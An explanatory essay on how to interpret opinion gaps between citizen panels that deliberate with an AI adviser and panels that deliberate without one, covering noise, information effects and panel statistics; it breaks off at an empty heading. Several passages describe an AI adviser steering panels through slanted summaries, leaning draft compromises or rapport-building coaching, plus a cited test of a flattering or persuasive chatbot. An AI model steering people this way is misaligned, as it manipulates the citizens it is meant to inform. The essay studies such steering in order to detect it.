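# Interpreting Divergence Between AI-Assisted and Unassisted Deliberation

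## The problem of two panels that disagree

A deliberative panel, or mini-public, is a small group of people who learn about a public question, discuss it and give a conclusion. The organisers usually pick the members by lottery so that the group roughly resembles the population it comes from. Most people have had little reason to study most public questions, and the panels are meant to find out what they would think after some study and argument. Recently, researchers have begun to give some panels an AI adviser, which may inform the members, question them, summarise for them or run their discussion.

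Suppose that several panels deliberate on a question with an AI adviser (assisted panels), and several comparable panels deliberate on the same question without one (unassisted panels). The two groups reach different conclusions. The difference between their conclusions is the divergence, or gap, and it is not obvious how to interpret it.

### How a panel deliberates

A recent panel of 40 randomly selected residents in Snohomish County, Washington, met over three weekends to consider how the local government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they spent a combined total of more than 1,000 hours and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus.

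Two panels' lists of approved recommendations are hard to compare. The deliberative poll, which James Fishkin of Stanford University devised in 1988, produces numbers instead. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the procedure. The organisers first survey a random, representative sample of the public on the issue. They then invite members of the sample to spend a weekend together and send them balanced briefing materials, which Fishkin and Luskin describe as laying out the arguments for and against each proposal. Participants talk in small groups, each with a trained moderator, and prepare questions for competing experts and politicians to answer in a full session. At the end, everyone answers the original survey questions again. A typical item is a proposal such as raising the federal minimum wage to $20 an hour, which each person rates from 0 (strongly opposed)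 to 10 (strongly in favour). The result of the poll is the change in answers between the two surveys.

Deliberation can change opinions a lot. Stanford counts more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. In South Korea in 2011, the share of participants who wanted to continue humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. In London in 2010, support for making officials disclose all their communications with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59%. These examples come from a page of selected results, so they are probably among the more striking ones. Still, they show that people who deliberate can change their minds a good deal without AI, so a large shift in opinion is not by itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

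A change in opinion also doesn't show that deliberation went well. Stanford holds that the changes "represent the conclusions the public would reach" with more information and more engagement. Two surveys alone cannot establish that, because they measure how much people's opinions changed, not why. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt state the further assumption this requires, that opinion in these polls shifts mainly because of good influences such as new information, reflection and discussion. That seems fair for a carefully run event, but it is still an assumption about unassisted panels, and anyone who uses them to judge assisted panels relies on it.

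### What an AI adviser does

"AI adviser" covers several different jobs. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an "expert on tap" that answers factual questions, either from vetted documents or by searching the web. Before the group meets, an AI system can also work with each member alone, either teaching the topic and testing the member's assumptions or coaching someone who struggles to put their views into words. Once the group meets, it can draft statements for a human mediator to edit, or do the mediating itself.

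The best-known mediator of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and tested in 2024. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predictions to select the top drafts, which the members then rank themselves. The members write criticisms of the winner, and the machine produces a revised set of statements. Tessler and colleagues report that participants endorsed these statements more than those of human mediators, and that the groups ended up less divided than they began. The machine weighted majority and minority opinions proportionally in the first round, but after the criticisms it tended to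 give the minority too much weight. A check found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and shifts in people's beliefs. The machine still influences what the group endorses, even though it never argues for a side, because it writes the drafts.

Other work divides the AI's tasks differently. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) divides them by stage: collecting people's input, reflection, exchanging arguments, and synthesis. It presents the AI as scaffolding for human reasoning, with participants who "determine the conclusions themselves". *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a design for an assistant that checks facts, summarises feedback, spots contradictions, builds arguments and generates explanations. Building arguments fits the description of scaffolding less well than checking facts does, because an assistant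 that builds an argument does some of the panel's reasoning.

Tessler and colleagues warn against designs that lead users to predetermined conclusions. They add that one-on-one coaching carries extra risks of manipulation because it builds rapport.

### Why keep panels without an adviser

The simplest reason to run a panel without an AI adviser is that if every panel has one, nobody can tell what effect it had. *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, a registered trial, therefore includes people who get no AI. While others talk with a language model that asks them Socratic questions, these participants write a paragraph of four or five sentences supporting their view, which shows the effect of reflection without AI. In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues separately vary whether students use AI to learn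 about the topic and whether they use it to bring different viewpoints together. Their experiment took place in Finland in spring 2026 with about 400 university students. Informing and mediating could well have different effects, which researchers couldn't tell apart if they always combined the two.

Kroner Dale and colleagues built DeliberationBench to judge an AI system's influence on people by how closely it resembles the influence of a deliberative poll. They call for human deliberation to continue over the long term, to keep producing new polls to compare against.

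Another worry is that a panel's mistakes could go unnoticed. Forethought's *Project ideas* points out that if people's sources of belief get bad enough, people may lose the judgement they would need to switch to better ones, and that this danger is greatest in fields such as ethics, which have few objective standards of correctness. A panel with a bad adviser on a moral question may never see a failure as clear as a collapsed bridge, and a group that reached its view by another route is one of the few things left to check against.

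The same consideration is relevant to the "long reflection", a hypothetical period in which humanity, after making itself reasonably safe, would work out what is of value before doing anything vast and irreversible. EA Forum's *Long reflection* credits the case for it to Toby Ord and William MacAskill, among others. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* says such deliberation might take thousands of years or only months, depending partly on whether people will defer to AI advisers. If most people did defer, they could compare their conclusions with those of groups that kept reflecting without the advisers.

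### An invented example

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. A field trial would release a small amount outdoors to see how the particles behave. Whether to permit such trials is a good question for a panel because the answer depends partly on facts most people do not know, such as how the particles spread and how long they stay up, and partly on questions that cannot be settled by measurement, such as who has the right to experiment on an atmosphere everyone shares.

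Imagine that an organiser recruits 288 people by lottery and sorts them, again by lot, into 24 panels of twelve. Twelve panels have an AI adviser throughout and twelve have none. The briefing booklet, the timetable and the moderators' instructions are the same for all. At the end each person rates their support for permitting field trials on a scale from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour). The average of the twelve ratings is the panel's score, and the average of the twelve panel scores is the result for that condition:

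| Condition | Panels | People | Mean support (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the adviser | 12 | 144 | 64 |
| Without the adviser | 12 | 144 | 50 |

The gap is 14 points. The example is pure invention, figures included, and the numbers say nothing about what real people think of geoengineering. (Nor can one set the 14 points beside the South Korean shift of 35. That was a change in the percentage of people who agreed with a statement, and this is a difference between average ratings.)

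### Four explanations of the gap

Perhaps the assisted panels knew more. The adviser might have told them, correctly, that the proposed trial would release too little material to affect anyone's weather, and people who had opposed the trial because they worried about the weather may have changed their minds. The *information effect* is the change in opinion that comes from learning relevant, true facts.

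The panels may also disagree because the adviser steered one of them. *Steering* moves a conclusion towards what the adviser favours, by a route that does not depend on the balance of good reasons. An AI system favours a conclusion in this sense if its output leans that way, whether or not the system wants anything. For example, it might list the benefits of a trial at length and the risks in passing, or each compromise it drafts might come out a little closer to yes than the discussion did. Kroner Dale and colleagues allow for something similar when they say that an AI could move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll does, but with faulty arguments or by presenting one side of the story.

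The gap might also be due to chance. Panels set up identically still reach different conclusions, because one happens to include a persuasive sceptic and another a persuasive enthusiast. This variation is *noise*, and with only twelve panels on each side, some of it will remain in the averages. Deliberative polls have the same problem, and Kroner Dale and colleagues concede that their benchmark has to assume that a different random sample would not have shifted in a dramatically different way.

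People tend to overlook *error on the unassisted side* because they treat the panels without a machine as normal and look for the fault in the others. Reaching 50 without a machine's help does not make it the right answer. A false rumour about poisoned rain may have gone round the unassisted panels with nobody to correct it, or members who were already uneasy may have made one another more uneasy. Only errors that affect the unassisted panels more than the assisted ones can help to explain a gap. If a loud speaker pulls every panel down ten points, with or without an adviser, both averages fall by ten and the difference stays the same.

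These explanations are not rivals in the sense that one has to win. As a first approximation one can treat the gap as a sum,

$$64 - 50 = 14 = I + S + E + N,$$

where *I* is the contribution of information, *S* of steering, *E* of errors that held the unassisted average down, and *N* of noise. Any of the terms can be negative. Here are some of the many ways to get to 14:

| What happened | *I* | *S* | *E* | *N* | Gap |
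|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only information | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Something of everything | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| The facts lowered support, steering raised it | −6 | 17 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| Real differences, partly hidden by luck | 9 | 0 | 9 | −4 | 14 |

An observer who sees only the two averages cannot tell these cases apart, though they call for very different responses. If only information moved the assisted panels, they learned something the unassisted panels would want to know. If the facts lowered support but steering raised it by more, the assisted panels ended up with more support despite having learned a reason for less. Even perfect agreement between the two sets of panels does not prove that the adviser is harmless, because a ten-point shift from information can cancel a ten-point shift from steering in the opposite direction.

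The sum is a simplification because its parts can interact and overlap. They interact if, for example, a panel accepts a slanted summary more readily after the adviser has got several facts right. They overlap if the unassisted panels believed the rumour about poisoned rain and the adviser corrected it for the assisted ones. The same few points could then be classed as either information or error, but should be counted only once.

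The summary "the AI changed the result" may be meant as a complaint or a compliment, and it fits every row of the table. In a loose sense, it fits even pure noise. An adviser that nudged each panel's conversation in a random direction would have altered all twelve assisted results, and the 14 points would still be luck. The summary is also one-sided, because "leaving out the AI changed the result" describes the same two numbers. Anyone who chooses one wording over the other has already partly decided who bears the burden of proof.

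On a stricter reading, the sentence means that the adviser's presence raised the average. The organiser assigned the panels by lot, so with enough of them the noise would shrink towards zero and the comparison would support that claim. But the comparison would measure only the sum *I* + *S* + *E*. An adviser that informs members, one that steers them and one that merely stops a rumour have all "changed the result". To separate the three terms, one would have to know what the adviser told the panels, what the members came to believe, and what happened in the rooms without an adviser.

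## Noise: how far apart similar panels end up by chance

Noise is the easiest of the four terms in the sum to measure, because it requires no opinion about the adviser or geoengineering. The organiser only has to run several panels under the same conditions and measure how far apart their conclusions are.

### Noise and bias

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, explain the difference between noise and bias with teams of friends at a shooting arcade. One team's shots show bias, a systematic error. They all land close together but well to one side of the bull's-eye, perhaps because the rifle has a bent sight. Another team's shots show noise, landing all over the target but centred roughly on the bull's-eye. An observer who sees only the backs of the targets, where the holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not, cannot tell which team came closest to the mark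 but can still see which teams scattered their shots.

Nobody has an answer key for a moral question such as whether to permit field trials, but anyone can calculate how widely the twelve unassisted panels' scores scatter. The usual measure is the *between-panel variance*, the average squared distance of the panels' scores from the mean of all panels in the same condition. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in points on the original scale. The positions of the assisted and unassisted clusters are harder to interpret, because steering and the correction of a false belief can both shift a whole cluster.

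In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Sibony defines noise as "unwanted variability in professional judgments" and stresses the word "unwanted". If two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong. Citizen panels are less clear-cut, since people with different values might reasonably reach different conclusions. This doesn't matter much for interpreting a gap between panels, because if the lottery happens to put more enthusiasts on the assisted side, the averages will differ whether or not anyone has made a mistake.

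### Why a panel counts as one observation

The 288 people in the example are not 288 independent observations. Members of a panel hear the same anecdotes and the same persuasive sceptic, so their final ratings tend to resemble one another. They could be treated as independent if each person had studied the booklet alone.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, showed this with 5,180 people at a live event. Each person wrote down estimates for general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had a minute per question to agree on an answer, and afterward each person gave a revised estimate alone. Discussion pulled the members of each group closer together and pushed the groups' averages further apart. The researchers link the wider spread to group polarization,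 the tendency of a group to end up further in the direction its members already leaned. Because people who had shared a group were partly repeating one another, averaging revised estimates from people in different groups gave a 26% smaller error than averaging the same number from people who had shared groups.

This doesn't mean the groups reasoned badly. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of 1,400 people's initial estimates. The groups discussed each factual question for a minute, so the size of the effect could be quite different after a weekend discussing a moral question. But the statistical problem arises whenever discussion makes panel members' views more alike.

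Suppose individual ratings of field trials have a standard deviation of 25 points. The average rating of twelve strangers would then vary by chance with a standard deviation of $25/\sqrt{12}$, or about 7. Now suppose the panels' scores have a standard deviation of 10. A correlation of only about 0.08 between members of the same panel is enough to produce this. With twelve panels on each side, an analyst who counted people instead of panels would put the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its chance error) at 2.9 points, when the correct figure is 4.1. If every panel had reached complete agreement, the 144 ratings on each side would amount to only twelve independent ratings, and counting people would make the standard error about three and a half times too small.

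### One panel a side, and twelve

The correct figure comes from a short formula. If panels in the same condition have a standard deviation of $s$ and there are $n$ panels on each side, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{s^2}{n}}.$$

If $s = 10$ and the organiser had run only one panel of each kind, the standard error of the gap between them would be $\sqrt{100 + 100}$, or about 14 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of at least 14 points about a third of the time. More fundamentally, nobody can calculate $s$ from one panel of each kind, because there is no second panel in the same condition to compare with. Most citizens' assemblies are in this position, including the one in Snohomish County.

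With twelve panels on each side, the standard error falls to $\sqrt{100/12 + 100/12}$, or about 4.1. The 14-point gap is now 3.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one experiment in 300. Something other than luck therefore probably separates the two sets of panels, but the size of its effect is less certain. The 95% interval runs from about 6 to 22 points, so the combined contribution of information, steering and error on the unassisted side could be less than half the observed gap or more than one and a half times as large.

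The standard deviation of 10 would be an estimate from only 24 panels, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 14. Even at 14, the gap would be 2.4 standard errors, which is still hard to attribute to chance.

### How far apart real panels land

The figure of 10 is part of the invention, and there are few real numbers to set beside it, because organisers rarely run the same panel several times. One exception is a set of three citizens' juries on wind farms, which met in Scottish towns in 2013 and 2014. Each jury spent two Saturdays on the same question with the same facilitators and the same timetable. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, measured the jurors' opinions of wind power on a scale from −12 to +12:

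| Jury | People | At the start | After hearing witnesses | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream | 15 | 2.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Helensburgh | 14 | 0.43 | −6.57 | −8.21 |
| Aberfeldy | 18 | 4.28 | 3.22 | 2.28 |

The standard deviation of the three averages tripled, from 1.9 to 5.7. On a 100-point scale, 5.7 would be about 24, more than twice the figure in the example.

That is too high as an estimate of chance alone, because the juries also differed in other ways. Aberfeldy had a large wind farm nearby, Helensburgh had a proposal for one, and Coldstream had neither. Two of the five witnesses were also different in Coldstream. But some of the spread does look like chance, since a few absences can change the discussion in a group of fourteen. The recruiters found that the people who failed to turn up in Helensburgh were mostly moderate supporters of wind energy, and the one juror there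 who favoured wind farms reported feeling like "the only one" throughout.

In the same data, counting people instead of juries can make a chance result look less likely than it is. Across all 47 jurors, opinion of wind power fell by 3.1 points after the witnesses had spoken. A test that treated the jurors as separate observations put the probability of so large a change by chance below 1%. When Thompson and colleagues allowed for the similarity between jurors in the same town, the probability rose to about 8%. Even 8% is probably too low, since the correction tends to understate the error when there are only three groups.

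People also change their answers without deliberating. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two large online deliberative polls, run with Meta in 2022 and 2023, on the metaverse and on generative AI. Both had control groups who answered the survey twice and did nothing else. The paper compared the two surveys using a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of people who kept their order minus the share who swapped. A value of 1 would mean that nobody had changed places. On the typical question in 2022, τ was only 0.30 in the control group, so if one control participant was more favourable than another in the first survey, there was about a 35% chance that the order had reversed by the second.

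Among deliberators, the chance was about 38%. In 2023 the corresponding figures were 31% and 34%. The extra reshuffling is probably real, since it appeared on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023. But most of the reshuffling seen among deliberators also happened among people who had not deliberated.

The control groups' opinions also drew closer together. Their variance rose on only 2 of the 71 questions in the first poll and 1 of the 44 in the second, and it typically fell by about 6 or 7%. An organiser who surveyed only assisted panels, before and after, could easily credit the adviser with convergence that came from asking the questions twice. In the geoengineering example, the unassisted panels guard against this, because any effect of repeated questioning that is common to both sides cancels out when the two are compared. Random variation remains, however. If each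 person's rating varied by 15 points from one week to the next, the average of twelve people would vary by about 4 points even without any discussion.

Once panel members start talking, the result depends a good deal on who speaks. In a third event, held with 38 American colleges and universities, Goyal and colleagues analyzed opinion by discussion room and scored every statement as opposed (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). In rooms where the average statement was half a point more supportive, average opinion moved 0.8 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. People who had said nothing on the topic also moved, though somewhat less. The briefing materials may have changed people's minds before they spoke, so this doesn't prove that the discussion changed opinions. If it did, ordinary differences in who spoke up would be enough to separate similar panels by about 8 points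 on the 100-point scale.

This scatter could come from who is on a panel or from the course its conversation happens to take. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, found that chance played a large role. They divided participants into parallel "worlds" and asked for their views on social issues. According to *The marginal majority effect*, which reanalyses the data, participants in eight worlds could see whether Republicans or Democrats in their own world had so far been more supportive, while those in two control worlds could not. Positions that Republicans adopted and Democrats opposed in one world were adopted by Democrats and opposed by Republicans in others. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, expected a similar effect in online juries but did not find it.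 They changed members' pseudonyms so that a jury could meet again without realising it. The reconvened juries judged similar cases as consistently as individuals did, partly because discussion strengthened the initial majority.

The second experiment is closer to a deliberative panel than Macy's, whose participants saw only a party signal and never exchanged arguments. This gives some reason to think that who is on a panel matters a lot. If so, the organiser can reduce the noise cheaply by surveying everyone beforehand and giving each panel a similar mix of starting opinions. The main remedy for accidents in the conversation itself is to run more panels.

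### Twelve panels, one model

The twelve assisted panels all used the same AI model, so the standard error of 4.1 applies only to claims about that model. The broader claim that AI assistance in general raises support for field trials would also have to account for chance variation from the choice of model.

Suppose that different models would shift panels by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 8 points. One model might raise support by 14 in the long run, another by 6, and another by 22. The organiser has drawn one model from this range, and running more panels with it will not show what the others would have done. If the organiser uses $m$ models and divides the twelve assisted panels equally among them, the standard error for AI assistance in general is

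$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{8^2}{m} + \frac{10^2}{12} + \frac{10^2}{12}}.$$

With one model, the standard error is about 9 points, so the 14-point gap is 1.6 standard errors rather than 3.4. Chance, including which model the organiser happened to pick, would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

| Panels on each side | Models | Claim is about | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
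|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | this model | 14.1 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 1 | this model | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 1 | AI assistance in general | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 4 | AI assistance in general | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 12 | AI assistance in general | 4.7 | 3.0 |

With a single model, the standard error for the general claim cannot fall below 8, even with a thousand panels. Giving each of the twelve panels a different model nearly halves the standard error without recruiting more people. However, the organiser then learns very little about any particular model, so this design is a poor choice for a government that has already decided which one to buy.

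The figure of 8 is invented, like the others. If most models influence people in much the same way, the true figure is lower and results from one model better predict results from the others. The calculation also assumes that the models are chosen at random, but a real organiser would probably choose from a few well-known ones.

### Why agreement between assisted panels can mislead

Suppose the assisted panels had a higher average and almost no scatter, with all twelve between 62 and 66. This would look like impressive confirmation, because twelve groups that had no contact with one another would have reached nearly the same result.

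The classic argument for trusting such agreement is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If all voters have the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and they are right or wrong independently of each other, then the majority's probability of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%. For example, if each panel is treated as a voter with a 60% chance of being right, the majority of eleven independent panels is right about 75% of the time.

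The independence condition is essential, and keeping the panels in separate rooms does not satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a "tempting mistake" to think that votes are statistically independent as soon as they do not influence one another. Voters who have never met can still go wrong together if something has influenced them all, such as misleading evidence. A shared adviser is also a shared influence. If it overstates how well scientists understand the behaviour of the particles, it may do so in all twelve rooms.

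Suppose the panels must also answer a factual question, whether a trial of the proposed size could noticeably affect rainfall, and an observer starts with even odds. All twelve assisted panels answer no. If the panels are independent and each has a 60% chance of being right, each answer multiplies the odds that "no" is correct by 1.5, and all twelve together raise them to about 130 to 1. If all twelve instead adopted the adviser's answer, and the adviser is right 60% of the time on questions like this, the odds are 1.5 to 1, the same as after asking one panel.

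Real panels would fall somewhere in between, since members argue with an adviser and sometimes ignore it. But even moderate dependence limits how much precision extra panels can add. If the errors in the panels' scores have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the average of twelve panels is only as precise as the average of about three independent ones, and adding more panels would never make it as precise as the average of four.

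Once the adviser's answers are held fixed, the remaining differences between panels could well be independent, but the theorem's other condition, that each panel is more likely to be right than wrong, may then fail. On a question where the adviser happens to be misleading, each panel might have only a 40% chance of being right. A majority of eleven panels would then be right about 25% of the time, and adding panels would lower that chance further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension, because holding more of the common causes fixed makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that voters are competent in every case.

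The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, which is doubtful for the part of the geoengineering question that depends on values. The warning about common causes applies even without that assumption. If a shared adviser drafts similar compromises for all twelve panels, the similarity of their verdicts largely reflects the adviser's influence, not twelve independent judgments.

In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Sibony says that replacing human judgement with an algorithm eliminates noise, but concedes that it could introduce a systematic bias. An adviser that only assists would leave some noise, but could still make panels' conclusions more alike. The formula would then give a smaller standard error, and the gap would look more secure. That would be correct for panels with that adviser, but it would not make their conclusion any more likely to be right.

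The unassisted panels are not fully independent either, because they all read the same booklet. An error in it could mislead both the assisted and unassisted panels, and agreement among all 24 would not reveal it.

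## Better information: what it means for one side to know more

If the assisted panels reached 64 because they knew more, their conclusion deserves extra weight. Anyone who wants to defend the adviser will therefore like this explanation, so "knowing more" needs a definition strict enough that the explanation can turn out to be false.

### Three conditions

One panel is better informed than another if its members hold more true beliefs that are relevant to the question, and if those beliefs are not a one-sided selection. A panel that fails any of these conditions can still look very well informed.

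Suppose the adviser cites a real study that gives the wrong figure for how long the particles stay in the air. Members who remember the figure and can name the study would get full marks on a quiz based on the adviser's notes, but they would have learned something false. General knowledge doesn't protect people from this. In *The Irrational Electorate*, the political scientist Larry Bartels describes a 1988 survey in which most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Reagan, though it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. He reports that such misperceptions are often most common among people who know a lot about politics in general.

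Relevance is harder to judge because it depends partly on what people care about. For example, an adviser could explain accurately how much large volcanic eruptions cool the planet. That bears on whether full-scale geoengineering would work, but the panel is deciding about a trial that releases too little to cool anything. A member who opposes the trial as a first step towards full deployment would still consider the eruptions very relevant, so the organiser cannot settle the question from the physics. One workable rule is to include any fact that some members would, on reflection, treat as a reason for or against the trial.

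An adviser could also tell a panel eight true and relevant things in favour of the trial and only one against. Equal numbers would not necessarily be fairer, since the evidence may favour the trial. The selection is one-sided if the omitted facts would, on balance, have made the panel less favourable to the trial. The members then know more than before, but they may be further from the view they would hold if they had heard the omitted facts too.

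### Estimating informed opinion

Nobody can observe what fully informed people would think, but political scientists have a way of estimating it. The estimate comes from an ordinary survey that asks people for their opinion, tests their knowledge and records their background. For a rating $y_i$ given by person $i$, the analyst fits

$$y_i = a + b\,k_i + c\,x_i + d\,k_i x_i + u_i,$$

where $k_i$ is the person's knowledge, from 0 (no answers right) to 1 (all right), $x_i$ is a background trait, and $u_i$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Real studies use many traits at once. The interaction term, $d\,k_i x_i$, allows the same knowledge to affect different kinds of people differently. The analyst then keeps everyone's traits as they are, sets everyone's knowledge to 1, and calculates what the equation predicts. Each person's predicted opinion moves by

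$$(1 - k_i)(b + d\,x_i),$$

which is the knowledge the person lacks, multiplied by the effect of knowledge on people like them. The average of these movements is the estimated information effect.

Suppose that all 288 people in the geoengineering example take a quiz and rate the trial before they meet. A quarter of them farm for a living ($x = 1$), and the fitted equation is

$$y = 40 + 20k - 4x - 12kx.$$

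Going from no right answers to full marks would raise a non-farmer's support by 20 points and a farmer's by 8, perhaps because some of the facts concern risks to crops. If everyone starts with half the answers right, average support is 50 among non-farmers, 40 among farmers and 47.5 overall. With full marks, it would be 60 among non-farmers, 44 among farmers and 56 overall. The estimated information effect is the overall rise of 8.5 points.

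In *Uninformed votes* (1996), Bartels applied the method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Because a vote is a choice and not a rating, he used a version of the equation that predicts probabilities. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the estimate for a fully informed voter with similar characteristics. Many of these deviations cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better.

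The main objection to the method is that it compares people who know a lot with other people who know less, instead of following the same people as they learn. The two groups may differ in ways the survey did not measure. People who trust scientists, for example, may read more about geoengineering and may also be more willing to let scientists run a trial. The equation would then show knowledge raising support even if learning facts had never changed anyone's mind. Controlling for age, income and education helps only to the extent that those traits predict trust in scientists, and they probably predict it poorly.

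Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher randomly chooses who receives the facts. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, combined surveys with such experiments. He found that specific facts, such as whether crime was rising or how much of the budget went on foreign aid, significantly influenced people's political judgements, and that measures of general knowledge did not adequately capture this. An organiser should therefore test panel members on field trials, not on science in general.

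Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, also checked the method by comparing the regression approach of Bartels, Althaus and others with a deliberative poll of the same people. The two gave broadly similar results. In both, the effect on overall opinion was usually modest, but it was large on a significant minority of issues. This is encouraging because the poll recorded actual learning. It is weaker support than a randomised experiment would give, though, because participants in a deliberative poll also talk to one another, which may change their opinions too.

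### Two signs of an information effect

If information explains the gap between the panels, the equation has two consequences that an organiser can check. Suppose a member's knowledge rises by $\Delta k_i$ during the event. If nothing else is at work, the member's rating should change by

$$\Delta y_i = (b + d\,x_i)\,\Delta k_i.$$

Averaged over all members, this means the side that learned more should have moved further in the direction of the estimated information effect. In the example, the effect is positive and the assisted panels are more favourable, so the result passes this check. If the estimated effect had been negative, extra knowledge could not explain why the assisted panels ended up higher. Passing the check proves much less than failing it, because an adviser might steer people in the same direction as the information would.

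The equation also gives the size of the gap that a difference in knowledge should produce. Suppose the assisted panels finish with 80% of the quiz right and the unassisted panels with 60%. Going from no correct answers to a perfect score shifts the average member by 17 points (three quarters of 20 plus a quarter of 8), so a lead of 20 percentage points in knowledge should produce a gap of about 3.4 points. The actual gap is 14. The other 10.6 points must come from something else, or from facts that the quiz left out.

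The other consequence is that, among people with similar traits, those who learned most should have changed their opinions most. The evidence from human panels is mixed. Thompson and colleagues cite one study of deliberative polls that found no effect of knowledge gain on opinion change, and others in which people who knew least at the start changed their opinions most. One possible reason for a null result is that the same fact can push people with different traits in opposite directions, leaving a simple correlation across everyone near zero. The comparison therefore has to be among similar people.

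Even a strong correlation between how much members learned and how far their ratings moved could mislead, because the keenest members may spend the longest with the adviser and so both learn the most and absorb the most of any slant. The members who learned nothing are more informative. If information is the whole explanation, their ratings should barely have changed, so a ten-point shift among them as well would mean that something other than the facts on the quiz was responsible.

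### When opinions move

It also helps to know when people change their minds. Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a citizens' jury on an environmental issue in Far North Queensland, Australia. The twelve jurors answered a survey at the start, after hearing the evidence, and after their formal discussion. Their attitudes changed far more during the information phase than during the discussion, and the jurors themselves reported the same.

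The information phase came first and lasted three times as long, which gave it an advantage. Goodin and Niemeyer reply that the changes were not continuous or proportional to the time spent. The study also had only twelve participants, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. In the three Scottish juries, average opinion of wind power fell mostly during the information phase, and Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern in opinions of local wind farms and of planning. On all three scales, the average fell by less than one point during the deliberation phase. The averages hardly changed during the two or three weeks the jurors had to reflect at home between the phases. In Canadian citizens' assemblies, the information had the most influence even though discussions were held before it as well as after.

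Facts alone may not explain the change. During the information phase, jurors also questioned witnesses and talked informally, and they knew they would soon have to defend their views to one another. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute much of the change to "deliberation within", the internal weighing of reasons that this prospect encourages. A 2011 mini-public in Ireland gives this explanation some support, because a control group that received the same information packs but did not deliberate changed its opinions less.

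For the geoengineering panels, this means an adviser that only answers questions and never joins the discussion could still have a large effect on the result. An organiser who looked for its influence only in discussion transcripts would probably miss most of it.

### Do people learn from chatbots?

The information explanation assumes that an AI adviser teaches people true things they wouldn't otherwise have learned. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,147 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. They then researched two of these topics, picked at random, with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements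 again.

Research raised belief in the true statements and lowered belief in the false ones, by about the same amount in both groups. On the statistical model's scale, the effect of research was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything within 0.05 of zero as negligible. The interval extends beyond that range in both directions, so the experiment found no difference but could not rule one out. A chatbot advantage half as large as the effect of research would still fit the data.

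Doing research also moved people's political opinions in a progressive direction, again about equally in the two groups. This matches the information explanation, which predicts that if both sides learn the same amount, both will move and no gap will open between them. The chatbot users finished a little sooner, in about 18 minutes on average compared with 20.

Whether an adviser helps one side know more therefore depends on what the other side has. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found that Americans who used ChatGPT to research crime rates and vaccine safety learned more than people with no outside help, but about as much as people who used Google. In a trial before the November 2024 referendums in California, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some voters a chatbot with access to the official voter guide and others a traditional digital guide. Voters with the chatbot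 answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. This comparison is the closest to the geoengineering example, where the unassisted panels have a booklet, and it suggests that the assisted panels could well know more, especially about details that a booklet covers but few people would find.

Luettgau and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,711 people in which they told GPT-4o to be persuasive, or to flatter users by supporting what they already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to people's beliefs. But the persuasive version argued for a side picked at random, and the main comparison pooled the two sides, so shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out and hidden an effect.

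### More claims, less accuracy

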